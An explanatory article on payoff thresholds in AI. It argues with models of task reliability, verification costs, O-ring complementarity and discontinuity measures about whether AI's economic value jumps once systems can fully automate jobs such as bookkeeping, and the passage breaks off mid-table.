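# Payoff thresholds and the value jump when AI can fully replace human workers

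## The claim that AI's value jumps when it can do a whole job

A payoff threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system's value rises steeply, even though the ability itself is rising steadily. Some forecasters place such a threshold near the point where a system can do a whole job without a person. They think AI is worth fairly little until it reaches that point and a great deal afterward. The idea comes up in economic arguments about how automation affects wages and output, and in discussions of AI risk, where people worry about a sudden change that few saw coming.

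The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, counts about 1.6 million bookkeeping and similar clerk jobs in 2024, with median pay of $49,210 a year. These clerks enter transactions, assign each cost and item of income to an account, produce reports, check the figures and reconcile the records. Suppose a small firm pays its only bookkeeper the median salary and buys an AI assistant that does nine-tenths of this work. The firm still has to pay the bookkeeper to handle the rest, such as a payment that matches no invoice or a client who has to be telephoned. If a later version can do those tasks too, the firm can stop paying the salary. To this employer, automating the last tenth of the work looks worth about $49,000 a year, and automating the first nine-tenths looks worth close to nothing.

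The example depends on the firm having only one bookkeeper, since it cannot employ a tenth of one. A company with ten bookkeepers could keep one or two and save the other salaries long before the software could do the whole job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 6% fall in these jobs between 2024 and 2034, because software lets fewer employees do the same amount of work.

Current AI systems look a little like the incomplete assistant. Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, has AI agents close the month's books at simulated businesses and grades the results point by point. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that, as of late November 2026, the best agent met 71.5% of the grading criteria on average, yet the models fully completed only a small share of the tasks on the first try. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*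 showed the same gap in July on a different set of tasks. At least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of those tasks, but no model fully solved 58% of them. Vendors are more confident. *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the bookkeeping company Pilot has announced a product that is supposed to cover the full scope of bookkeeping, though a seller's description is weak evidence compared with a graded test.

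### The argument and its terms

Written out, the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Partial automation of a job is worth little.
2. Full automation of the same job is worth a great deal.
3. AI systems pass from partial to full automation near human level, over a fairly short stretch of improvement.
4. So the value of AI leaps near human level, even if its ability has risen steadily all along.

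Much of the disagreement over this claim comes from using its terms inconsistently. *Capability* means what an AI system can do, measured on a technical scale such as its error rate or the length of the tasks it completes. *Value* means what that capability is worth to someone, in money, output or power. A *task* is one piece of work within a job, such as reconciling a bank statement. Under *partial automation*, machines do some of a job's tasks and people do the rest, while under *full automation* machines do every task, so the job needs no person.

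In economics, a *complement* is an input that makes another input more valuable, and a *substitute* is one that can take another's place. The nine-tenths assistant is mostly a complement to the bookkeeper, who can now do more in each hour, while the complete version is a substitute. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) describes a debate about this change on a much larger scale, in which leading economists warn that AI that performs consistently well in every domain could make machines closer substitutes for labor and erode the value of human skills.

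The premise that full automation differs in kind from nearly full automation seems right, at least for workers. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen 2016) reports that in the nineteenth century machines took over 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Cloth had become cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that more weavers were needed for the remaining 2%. If machines had taken over that 2% too, there would have been no weaving jobs, however much cloth people bought.

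But the same history is evidence against the premise that partial automation is worth little. The first 98% was worth a great deal to anyone who bought cloth. Murray (2025) describes a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster. That is worth something to their employers, even though all the employers kept an accountant. So the premise cannot hold for all jobs. In some jobs, though, partial automation might be worth much less than its share of the work suggests, because a person still has to do the rest and the employer cannot sell more of the product.

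There is very little historical evidence about what happens when a whole job can be automated. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census forward to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Other occupations disappeared because demand for them collapsed. Predictions of full automation have also been premature. In 2013, Carl Frey, Michael Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers judged that the technology of the day could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and auditors. Bessen noted that three years later nobody had completely automated any of them.

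Forecasters who expect a leap are usually thinking of more than one occupation. The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and says world-changing effects would begin at roughly that point. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) expects "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once they can learn on the job. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of a "drop-in remote worker".

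### How to measure a jump

"Leap" and "discontinuity" are vague terms without a scale. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a scale that works for any technology. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would lead one to expect. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. For example, a jump in computer chess in 2007 equaled a bit over five years of earlier progress.

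The calculation has one more step, which is to take off the years that really passed:

*size of discontinuity = (new level − last level) ÷ past yearly progress − years elapsed*

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly breaks from it.

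In an invented example for the small firm, the share of the bookkeeper's work that AI can do has risen by ten percentage points a year to 90%, and the firm's yearly saving has risen by $1,000 a year to $9,000. A year later, the software does all the work and the firm saves a salary of about $49,000. The share of work has risen by its usual ten points, so it shows no discontinuity. But the same improvement in the software has raised the saving by $40,000, which would have taken 40 years at the earlier rate. Because it took one year, the discontinuity is 39 years.

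The size of the jump in real cases depends just as heavily on the metric. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. They were not clearly an improvement in cost-effectiveness, although the evidence on that is weak. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, but AI Impacts doubts that it was a large jump in terms of cost. The assumed shape of the trend matters too. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if one assumes exponential growth in ship size, but 11 or 13 years early if the trend was already curving sharply upward.

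AI Impacts excludes discontinuities that come only from counting something new. For example, the number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which would count as infinitely many years of progress. "Number of occupations that AI can do completely" is the same kind of metric. It will jump when AI can first do a whole occupation, whatever the consequences, so evidence that AI's value jumps has to come from a quantity with a past record, such as profit or output per dollar.

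Across 38 technological trends, AI Impacts found ten events that produced robust discontinuities, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain such jumps, so the count is roughly an upper limit on how common they are. Most of the jumps were in features such as ship size or building height, which are only part of what people want from a ship or building. Few of the trends measured value after accounting for costs, which is the kind of jump the claim about AI requires.

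### Two arguments for a threshold

Katja Grace of AI Impacts began collecting arguments for sudden AI progress in early 2018. *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) explains that she did so because a long debate over whether advanced AI would let a small group take over the world had changed few minds, and much of the evidence was in private conversations. Two of the arguments concern AI's value.

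AI Impacts uses the term *payoff thresholds* for points where steady progress can produce a sudden jump in value, and illustrates the idea with boats. Boats may gain a little range and seaworthiness every year until one can reach the next island for the first time. If the island has something worth trading for, the value of boats then rises sharply, even without a sharp change in boatbuilding. By the same reasoning, steady progress in AI could produce a sudden change in economic value, or in the ability to take over the world.

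The boat argument applies to any technology and gives no reason to expect a value jump from AI in particular. The other entry, the *human-competition threshold*, is meant to provide one. People do most of the world's work, so a small improvement, from slightly worse than a person to slightly better, would make a machine the better choice for an enormous amount of work. This doesn't require any particular level of intelligence to be special in nature. Few technologies overtake anything as widespread and important as human beings, which would explain why AI should have a value jump even if such jumps are rare elsewhere.

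The bookkeeping case is similar to the human-competition argument, but it is about coverage rather than quality. In the bookkeeping case, the employer keeps paying the bookkeeper until the software can do every task. In the human-competition argument, the machine gets the work when it does it better or more cheaply than the person. A system could reconcile accounts better than every bookkeeper and still be unable to telephone a client. Another could do every task in the job, but so badly that nobody would buy it.

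AI Impacts judged both arguments weak, and both verdicts still stood when it last modified the text in September 2023. But it noted that many thinkers disagree with it on the wider topic of discontinuous progress near AGI, and it called that question open.

### Whether value jumps, capability jumps, or progress is merely fast

People who say that AI will "take off suddenly" may mean that its value will jump, that its capability will jump, or that it will improve very quickly while staying on its existing trend. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

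The claim about whole jobs is about AI's value rather than its capability. In the invented figures above, capability stays on trend throughout, so a firm's sudden saving of a salary isn't evidence of a breakthrough in AI. Others expect capability itself to jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the view that general intelligence may have a critical threshold, so that a machine becomes "far more powerful once the last gear is added". Supporters point to the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, which share most of their DNA. If they are right, value might well jump too, but this doesn't necessarily follow, since nuclear explosives were a vast technical leap that brought no clear gain in cost-effectiveness.

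Growth can be fast without being discontinuous. A capability that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but if it has been doubling at that rate for a long time, there is no discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. A bookkeeper who first notices the change after five years may be just as astonished as if it had been sudden.

These differences determine what kind of warning people get. If only value jumps, AI companies' revenue and the employment figures may show little until late, even as technical tests show the systems closing in on the full list of tasks. A government that waits for payroll numbers to fall before it plans for displaced workers will then start late. Low earnings would also be weak evidence that the systems are incapable. If capability jumps, the tests may give no warning either. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take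 off?* argues that nobody knows where such thresholds lie or how close present systems are to them. Fast progress on a steady trend is easier to forecast but may leave only months to act. Slow progress is also risky, because people can get used to each small change and fail to react to the total.

According to AI Impacts, the question also matters because a large discontinuity would make big shifts of power more likely and change which research is useful. Work on how to prepare for a discontinuity, or how to get warning of one, would matter more than extending present trends to estimate when AI will reach human level. The question matters for gradualists too. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the view that AI will spread and have its effects much as earlier technologies did, unless and until some future discontinuity arrives, for instance through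 AI that improves itself.

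## How steady progress in ability can produce a sudden rise in value

Let *C* be a system's capability and *V* its value to a particular buyer. As long as the buyer's circumstances stay the same, value depends on capability, so *V = f(C)* for some function *f*. The speed at which value rises is the steepness of that function times the speed at which capability rises:

*dV/dt = f′(C) × dC/dt*

A payoff threshold is a range of *C* in which *f* is steep. For the small firm with one bookkeeper, *f* is nearly flat until the software can do the whole job, and then it rises by the bookkeeper's salary.

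Uranium gives a physical example. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. If Anyone Builds It describes how adding a little uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above one. At 0.99, a thousand neutrons dwindle to practically nothing after a thousand rounds of splitting. At 1.01, they grow to about 21 million, even though the collisions work the same way.

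Inferring capability from value is much less safe. A sudden rise in *V* could come from a steep *f*, a jump in *C*, or a change in *f* itself. If the bookkeeper's wage doubled, software that could do the whole job would immediately be worth about twice as much, with no change to its code. So showing that capability jumped requires a separate measurement of it, such as the error rate on a fixed set of tasks.

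### Tasks with many steps

One common source of a steep *f* is work in which many steps all have to go right. If a system gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. A system that gets 95% of steps right will finish a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and a further gain of just 0.9 percentage points per step, to 99.9%, raises that to 90%.

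How sudden this looks depends on how accuracy improves. If accuracy rises by one percentage point a year from 96%, success on the whole task goes from 2% to 5%, 13%, 37% and then 100%, so most of the gain comes in the final year. If the error rate instead halves every year from the same starting point, success goes from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%, which is still quick, but no single year stands out.

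Errors are independent when an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors often cluster. In the extreme case, a system gets every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest. Its accuracy per step is still 95%, but it finishes 95% of tasks, compared with fewer than 1% if its errors were independent.

The formula also assumes that a single error ruins the task. If the system repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the failure rate per step drops from *1 − p* to *(1 − p)(1 − r)*. A system with 95% accuracy that repairs 80% of its errors does as well as one with 99% accuracy, and if it repairs 98% of them, it matches one with 99.9%. So a system can cross the threshold by getting better at correcting its errors, even if its first attempts are no more accurate.

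Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how long a task a system can complete. Under the same two assumptions, the number of steps it can manage with success rate *s* is

*H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)*

If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 693. Scores on tests of short questions may therefore level off as accuracy nears 100%, just when the length of task the AI can complete is growing fastest.

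They then tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of five-letter words, and asked it to keep a running total as the words arrived. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best of them, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy on the running total within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that fall would have taken 69 turns, so per-turn accuracy must have dropped along the way.

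Part of the reason was that earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Reasoning also helped models do much more in a single turn. With a pass mark of 80%, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude-4 Sonnet one in 1,900, so a test of single steps would have shown almost no difference between them.

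But these results measure length, and Sinha and colleagues only suggest that length might indicate economic value, since employers often pay people for their time. If value were proportional to length, steady exponential growth in length would produce steady exponential growth in value, with no jump. A jump happens only if a buyer wants a task of a particular length or level of reliability. Adding up numbers is also much simpler than most paid work, where an agent has many possible actions and can often undo a mistake.

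### How quickly agents become reliable

Most jobs don't divide neatly into a known number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a person needs for it instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

*success rate = 2^(−t/T₅₀)*

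Here *t* is the length of the task and *T₅₀* is the length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

The model implies that agents reach high reliability long after moderate reliability. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of *T₅₀*, the length for 99% about a seventieth, and the length for 99.9% about a seven-hundredth. Ord combined this with the finding in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI testing organization METR, that *T₅₀* had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, an agent reaches 99% on a given task about four years after it reaches 50%, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes another two years. The value of the same system could therefore rise sharply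 years later for a buyer who needs fewer mistakes than for one who can tolerate more.

Ord's evidence was suggestive at best. He drew exponential curves over METR's published success rates and found that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 59-minute tasks 50% of the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The second length is about a quarter of the first, whereas an exponential curve would make it about a third.

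Hamilton (2026) then refitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. Its shape number, *k*, is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if the rate falls as a task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the failure rate probably isn't constant after all. He added that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and that the two curves' estimates of how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20. He called such estimates "deeply uncertain".

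The declining failure rate is now in doubt too. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and at long durations nearly all the successes come from the easy ones. The average curve therefore flattens, as if agents became less likely to fail as they worked, even if the failure rate on each task is constant. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a curve sets only a lower limit on *k*, so it can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

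Zhao also ran an experiment that casts doubt on the assumption that accuracy per step is fixed. A small open model did a chain of 24 arithmetic steps, either as a complete task or as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when more steps followed. A second model, tested on 48 and 96 steps, showed a gap of 32 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. These were small models doing arithmetic, but if agents behave similarly in real work, *p* falls as *n* grows, and long tasks are further off than accuracy on short ones suggests.

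The dispute over *k* matters because *k* determines how abruptly an agent becomes reliable. If *T₅₀* keeps doubling every seven months and *k* stays fixed, going from 50% to 99% success takes about six years when *k* is 0.6, a little under four when it is 1, and under two when it is 2. The low values describe averages over many different tasks, and the value for a single task may be higher. Zhao compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found values above 1 for most leading models, but only under assumptions that METR's data can't verify. A buyer with one task could therefore see a sharper threshold than the average curve shows.

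### The cost of checking

A system that is right 90% of the time can still be useful if someone checks its work. In an invented example, a bank reconciliation costs $100 when a person does it and $2 when an AI attempts it. A person can check the AI's result for $30, and an uncaught mistake costs the firm $2,000. Let *q* be the chance that the AI gets the whole reconciliation right.

If a person checks every result and redoes the bad ones, the expected cost is $2 + $30 + (1 − *q*) × $100. This is less than $100 when *q* is above 32%. In general, an attempt is worth making when

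*q > (cost of the attempt + cost of the check) ÷ cost of doing the work by hand*

Almost all of the 32% threshold comes from the cost of checking, so making the AI free would lower it only to 30%. Above the threshold, each extra percentage point of *q* saves the firm another $1 because it has to redo less work. Even with a perfect AI, the firm can't save more than $68 while it pays for checks.

If nobody checks, the expected cost is $2 + (1 − *q*) × $2,000. Skipping the check becomes the cheaper choice when

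*1 − q < cost of the check ÷ (cost of an uncaught mistake − cost of redoing the work)*

With these figures, the error rate has to be below $30 ÷ $1,900, or about 1.6%, for full replacement to pay off. Below that rate, each percentage point cut from the error rate is worth $20 instead of $1, because it prevents expensive mistakes rather than cheap repairs.

| Chance the AI is right | Saving if a person checks | Saving if nobody checks |
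|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18 | −$902 |
| 90% | $58 | −$102 |
| 98% | $66 | $58 |
| 99% | $67 | $78 |
| 99.9% | $68 | $96 |

The firm therefore gains first when AI saves money even with its work checked, and again when the work no longer needs checking. If the reconciliation has 100 independent steps, AI isn't worth trying at 98% accuracy per step. At 99% the firm saves about $5, at 99.9% it saves $58, and at 99.99% it can drop the check and save $78.

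If a firm knew *q*, this value curve would bend at the second point but not jump. But the firm has to estimate *q*, and to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.6%, it would need to check about 190 reconciliations in a row without finding a mistake. Suppose the AI's true error rate has been 0.5% for a year before the firm trusts it enough to stop checking. The saving then rises from about $68 to $88 overnight, even though the software hasn't improved.

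The second threshold also varies greatly between jobs. If an uncaught mistake cost $1 million instead of $2,000, the firm would have to keep checking until the error rate fell to about three in 100,000. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing between two failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 test tasks, so the firm might keep checking long after it needed to.

### Pass-or-fail scores and "emergent" abilities

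Researchers have argued since the early 2020s about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Some abilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, seemed to appear only in larger models and to be unpredictable from the trend in smaller ones. Researchers called such abilities *emergent*. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how people scored the answers.

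A score that gives credit only if every digit is right behaves like *pⁿ*, where *p* is the chance of getting each digit right and *n* is the number of digits. As *p* improves smoothly, the score can stay near zero and then climb steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues took arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models and rescored them by how far each was from the correct answer, and the jump disappeared. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scores, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong.

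Any pass mark can turn steady progress into a sudden rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a model with an underlying score *Z* and a test that measures only how often *Z* exceeds some mark. If *Z* varies little from one attempt to the next, the pass rate rises sharply as the average *Z* gradually passes the mark.

Later experiments found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice exams rose sharply once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under smooth scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points. On an addition task, the models at many sizes split into a group that had learned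 to handle longer numbers and a group that hadn't, with few in between. The share of models that had learned to do so mostly rose gradually with size. Someone who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump even if the average over many models would rise gradually.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside small language models. Throughout training, they measured the probability that each model gave to the correct next word or symbol. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, this probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. At the same time, the model changed which earlier parts of the text it drew on. Copying the new pattern into the version saved just before the rise reproduced most of the improvement.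 This is good evidence of a jump in capability, at least for narrow skills in models with no more than 410 million parameters. However, the jump occurred during training, and it tended to come earlier in larger models.

So scoring explains many, but probably not all, of the reported jumps. Even where it does, the jump may matter to a buyer. A payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit is as useless as one with five wrong digits, so the pass-or-fail score is closer to value than the smooth one. A translation with one bad sentence, however, is still worth most of its price. The rescoring by Schaeffer and colleagues removes a jump from *C*, but whether *V* still has one depends on the job.

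### The precursor with 95% of the technology

In a 2021 exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about how far a nearly complete technology foreshadows the effects of the complete one. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, and Christiano is an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had written in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and would already transform the world nearly as much.

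Yudkowsky granted the first half, in some sense, but thought the second half didn't follow, because a precursor can have 95% of the technology and far less than 10% of the impact. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet none has got a spaceship a tenth of the way to the Moon. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also asked for an example of a company that came before Amazon, had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas, and is now worth a tenth as much.

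Yudkowsky's argument is strong because a few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the general rule he was attacking, that having nearly all of a technology brings at least a good part of its effect. The counterexamples don't show that AI will be another exception, and he said he was only describing possibilities nobody had ruled out.

Yudkowsky's examples don't all involve the same kind of jump. The first nuclear reactor is the clearest case of a threshold without a leap in the technology. He noted that an hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, crossed a value threshold because, in his account, it was the first version accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding those shapes. Amazon's value depends on its position relative to competitors, so a nearly identical company with technology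 almost as good might earn little.

The Go program AlphaGo looks more like a capability jump. Yudkowsky said that it added only a little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. The Wright Flyer also crossed a capability threshold when it first flew, but its flights in 1903 covered less than 300 meters and it carried no paying passengers. Commercial value came later, with aircraft that could fly much further. Sometimes a gain in capability has almost no value. Yudkowsky's example was designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, which does little good when other steps cause most of the delay.

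Chimpanzees and humans are the hardest case to classify. The difference in impact is enormous, but impact is *V*, so we can't infer from it how *C* changed. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that our ancestors' brains grew gradually until they were three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's. AI Impacts doubts that individual intelligence explains human success at all, since that success might owe more to language and other ways of sharing discoveries.

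In his essay, Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that chimpanzees are nearly useless because "they aren't optimized to be useful". Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which may have improved gradually while usefulness, a side effect, rose suddenly. AI developers aim at usefulness directly, so he expected it to rise much more smoothly. AI Impacts makes a similar argument and infers that if someone did optimize for human-like success, it should be possible to make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that are like humans but somewhat worse.

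Yudkowsky replied that wanting such intermediate designs doesn't mean they exist. Evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human by adding relatively few genes, and humans can do nuclear physics, which none of their ancestors needed to do. So at least one small change in design has brought competence in a huge range of new areas, and AI developers might come across another. He allowed that current training methods follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

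The disagreement depends on whether there are useful designs all the way along the path to human-level AI. There have been many so far. For example, accountants were serving more clients with AI assistants that couldn't have done their jobs, as Christiano would expect. But this is evidence about the part of *f* that AI has already covered, and *f* could still be steep further on.

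## Why one missing task can hold down the value of the rest

*f* could be steep near the end partly because the tasks in a job often depend on one another. If a bookkeeper gets nine accounts right and the tenth badly wrong, a bank reviewing the books can't treat them as 90% correct.

### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer gave this idea its best-known form in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. Leaving out capital and other details, it is

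*Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ*

Here *Y* is output as a share of the best possible, and each *q* is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. The formula resembles the one for a chain of steps that must all succeed, but *q* can describe how well someone does a task, not just whether they complete it.

Ten tasks at 0.9 multiply to an output of 0.35. Perfecting one of them raises output by only 0.04. Perfecting nine raises output to 0.9, and perfecting the tenth adds the final 0.10. The last improvement is worth about two and a half times as much as the first, but it is only 15% of the total gain. If the last task is only slightly worse than the others, the model has no meaningful threshold.

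Value jumps when the last task is improved if that task had lagged far behind the others. Suppose output is the product of the quality scores of ten tasks. With nine perfect tasks and a tenth at 0.05, output is 0.05, and raising the tenth to 0.9 adds 0.85. The same improvement would add only 0.33 if the other nine were at 0.9. The tasks are complements, so doing one very badly removes most of the value of doing the others well.

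But a firm whose software does the tenth task at 0.05 will normally keep a person on that task. The person does it at 0.9, so output is also 0.9, and the firm pays a wage instead of losing almost all its output. The person's work also becomes more valuable. In a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes, David Autor pointed out that when automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps are worth more. How much more depends partly on what people do with the time that machines have freed.

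### What happens to the worker's time

In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb added the worker's time to Kremer's model. In their set-up, as explained in the essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks. Spending *hₛ* hours on a task produces quality *a × hₛ*, where *a* is the worker's productivity. For any task, the firm can instead rent a machine at cost *r*. The machine does the task at a fixed quality *θ*, and the worker spends no time on it.

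For a fixed total, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so the worker does best to divide the time evenly. Each task gets *h/n* hours, and output is *(ah/n)ⁿ*. Once the firm has automated *k* tasks, each of the others gets *h/(n − k)* hours, and output becomes

*Y(k) = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

This reallocation of time, which Gans and Goldfarb call "focus", makes even fairly poor machines useful. If the worker has ten tasks, automating one raises output as long as the machine is at least 39% as good as the worker was at that task. If nine are automated, the machines must be at least 77% as good for output to rise.

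Machines also cost money. While the firm keeps the worker, it pays the same wage however many machines it rents, so it should choose the *k* that maximizes *p × Y(k) − r × k*, where *p* is the price of a unit of output.

Take an invented consultant with four tasks: research, analysis, writing and presenting. Let a quality of 1 be what the consultant achieves with a quarter of the working time on each, which produces output worth $100 an hour. A machine for any one task costs $130 an hour. This is what the firm has left, before wages, after paying for the machines:

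| Machine quality (*θ*) | No machines | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $100 | $83 | $64 | −$98 |
| 0.95 | $100 | $95 | $101 | −$47 |
| 1.00 | $100 | $107 | $140 | $10 |
| 1.10 | $100 | $131 | $224 | $142 |
| 1.25 | $100 | $166 | $365 | $391 |

At a quality of 0.95, one machine raises output by $125 but costs $130, so it isn't worth renting by itself. A second machine raises output by another $136, because the consultant can then spend half their time on each of the two remaining tasks, and this makes the pair worth renting. As quality improves smoothly, the firm therefore goes from no machines to two at about 0.949, and adds a third at about 1.22.

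All three of Gans and Goldfarb's main results appear in this example. Automating one task changes the return to automating another, so a firm that judges each task separately can make the wrong choice. A firm may automate several tasks at once even though the machines improve steadily. Labor income can also rise under partial automation. With two machines of quality 1, the firm has $140 an hour left instead of $100, some of which might go to the consultant. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, describes how demand for human work on the remaining steps rises while automation is partial and falls once it is complete.

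However, adoption can jump without a jump in value. When the firm rents its first two machines, its output jumps from $100 an hour to $360, but the machines cost $260, so at that moment the firm gains nothing. Its gains then grow by about $7.60 for each further 0.01 of machine quality. Any firm that knows its options and can switch freely will switch as soon as the new arrangement is as good as the old one, so its value curve can bend sharply at that point but can't jump.

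The bundle also depends on the machines being expensive. If each one cost $50 an hour instead of $130, the firm would adopt them one at a time, at qualities of about 0.63, 0.76 and 1.10. AI software is often cheap to run, which makes gradual adoption more likely, although fitting it into a firm's other systems may be expensive.

In the model, the last task is the hardest one for a machine to match the worker on, which complicates the expectation that this task holds most of the value. A consultant who does only one task spends all their working time on it and reaches a quality of 4. A machine of quality 1.25 is good enough to take over the third task, but it would cut output by more than two-thirds if it took over the fourth. The reason to automate the last task therefore has to come from the wage the firm would save.

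That conclusion relies on quality rising in proportion to time, without limit, but many tasks aren't like this. A bookkeeper with all day to telephone one client won't do it eight times as well as one with an hour. In a podcast conversation, *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, Benzell and Fradkin discussed a similar worry about moving effort between tasks. Benzell said that if height suddenly stopped mattering in basketball, he couldn't turn his height into agility. Fradkin called this a straw man and said that automating one part of someone's work can still make that person more productive. He later agreed that a worker could take the freed time as leisure. If extra time doesn't improve the remaining tasks, each machine multiplies output by the same factor, as in Kremer's model, so the later machines add the most output.

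### Why an awkward step in the middle matters

Tasks can also depend on each other because of their order. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does only the analysis, the data scientist has to check it, but if AI does everything from finding the data to drafting the report, the data scientist can check just the report. The paper calls an unbroken run of AI steps like this a *chain*.

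In their model, a person needs time *tᴹ* to do a step by hand, or *tᴬ* to instruct an AI and check its attempt. The AI succeeds with probability *q*, and the person repeats the attempt until it works. So the expected time for a single AI step is *tᴬ ÷ q*. For a chain, every step has to succeed, but the person checks only the last one:

*expected time for a chain = tᴬ of the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)*

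Lengthening a chain makes failure more likely but removes a check. Demirer and colleagues work through three consecutive steps, whose times can be read as minutes:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with its check | Chance of success | AI step on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
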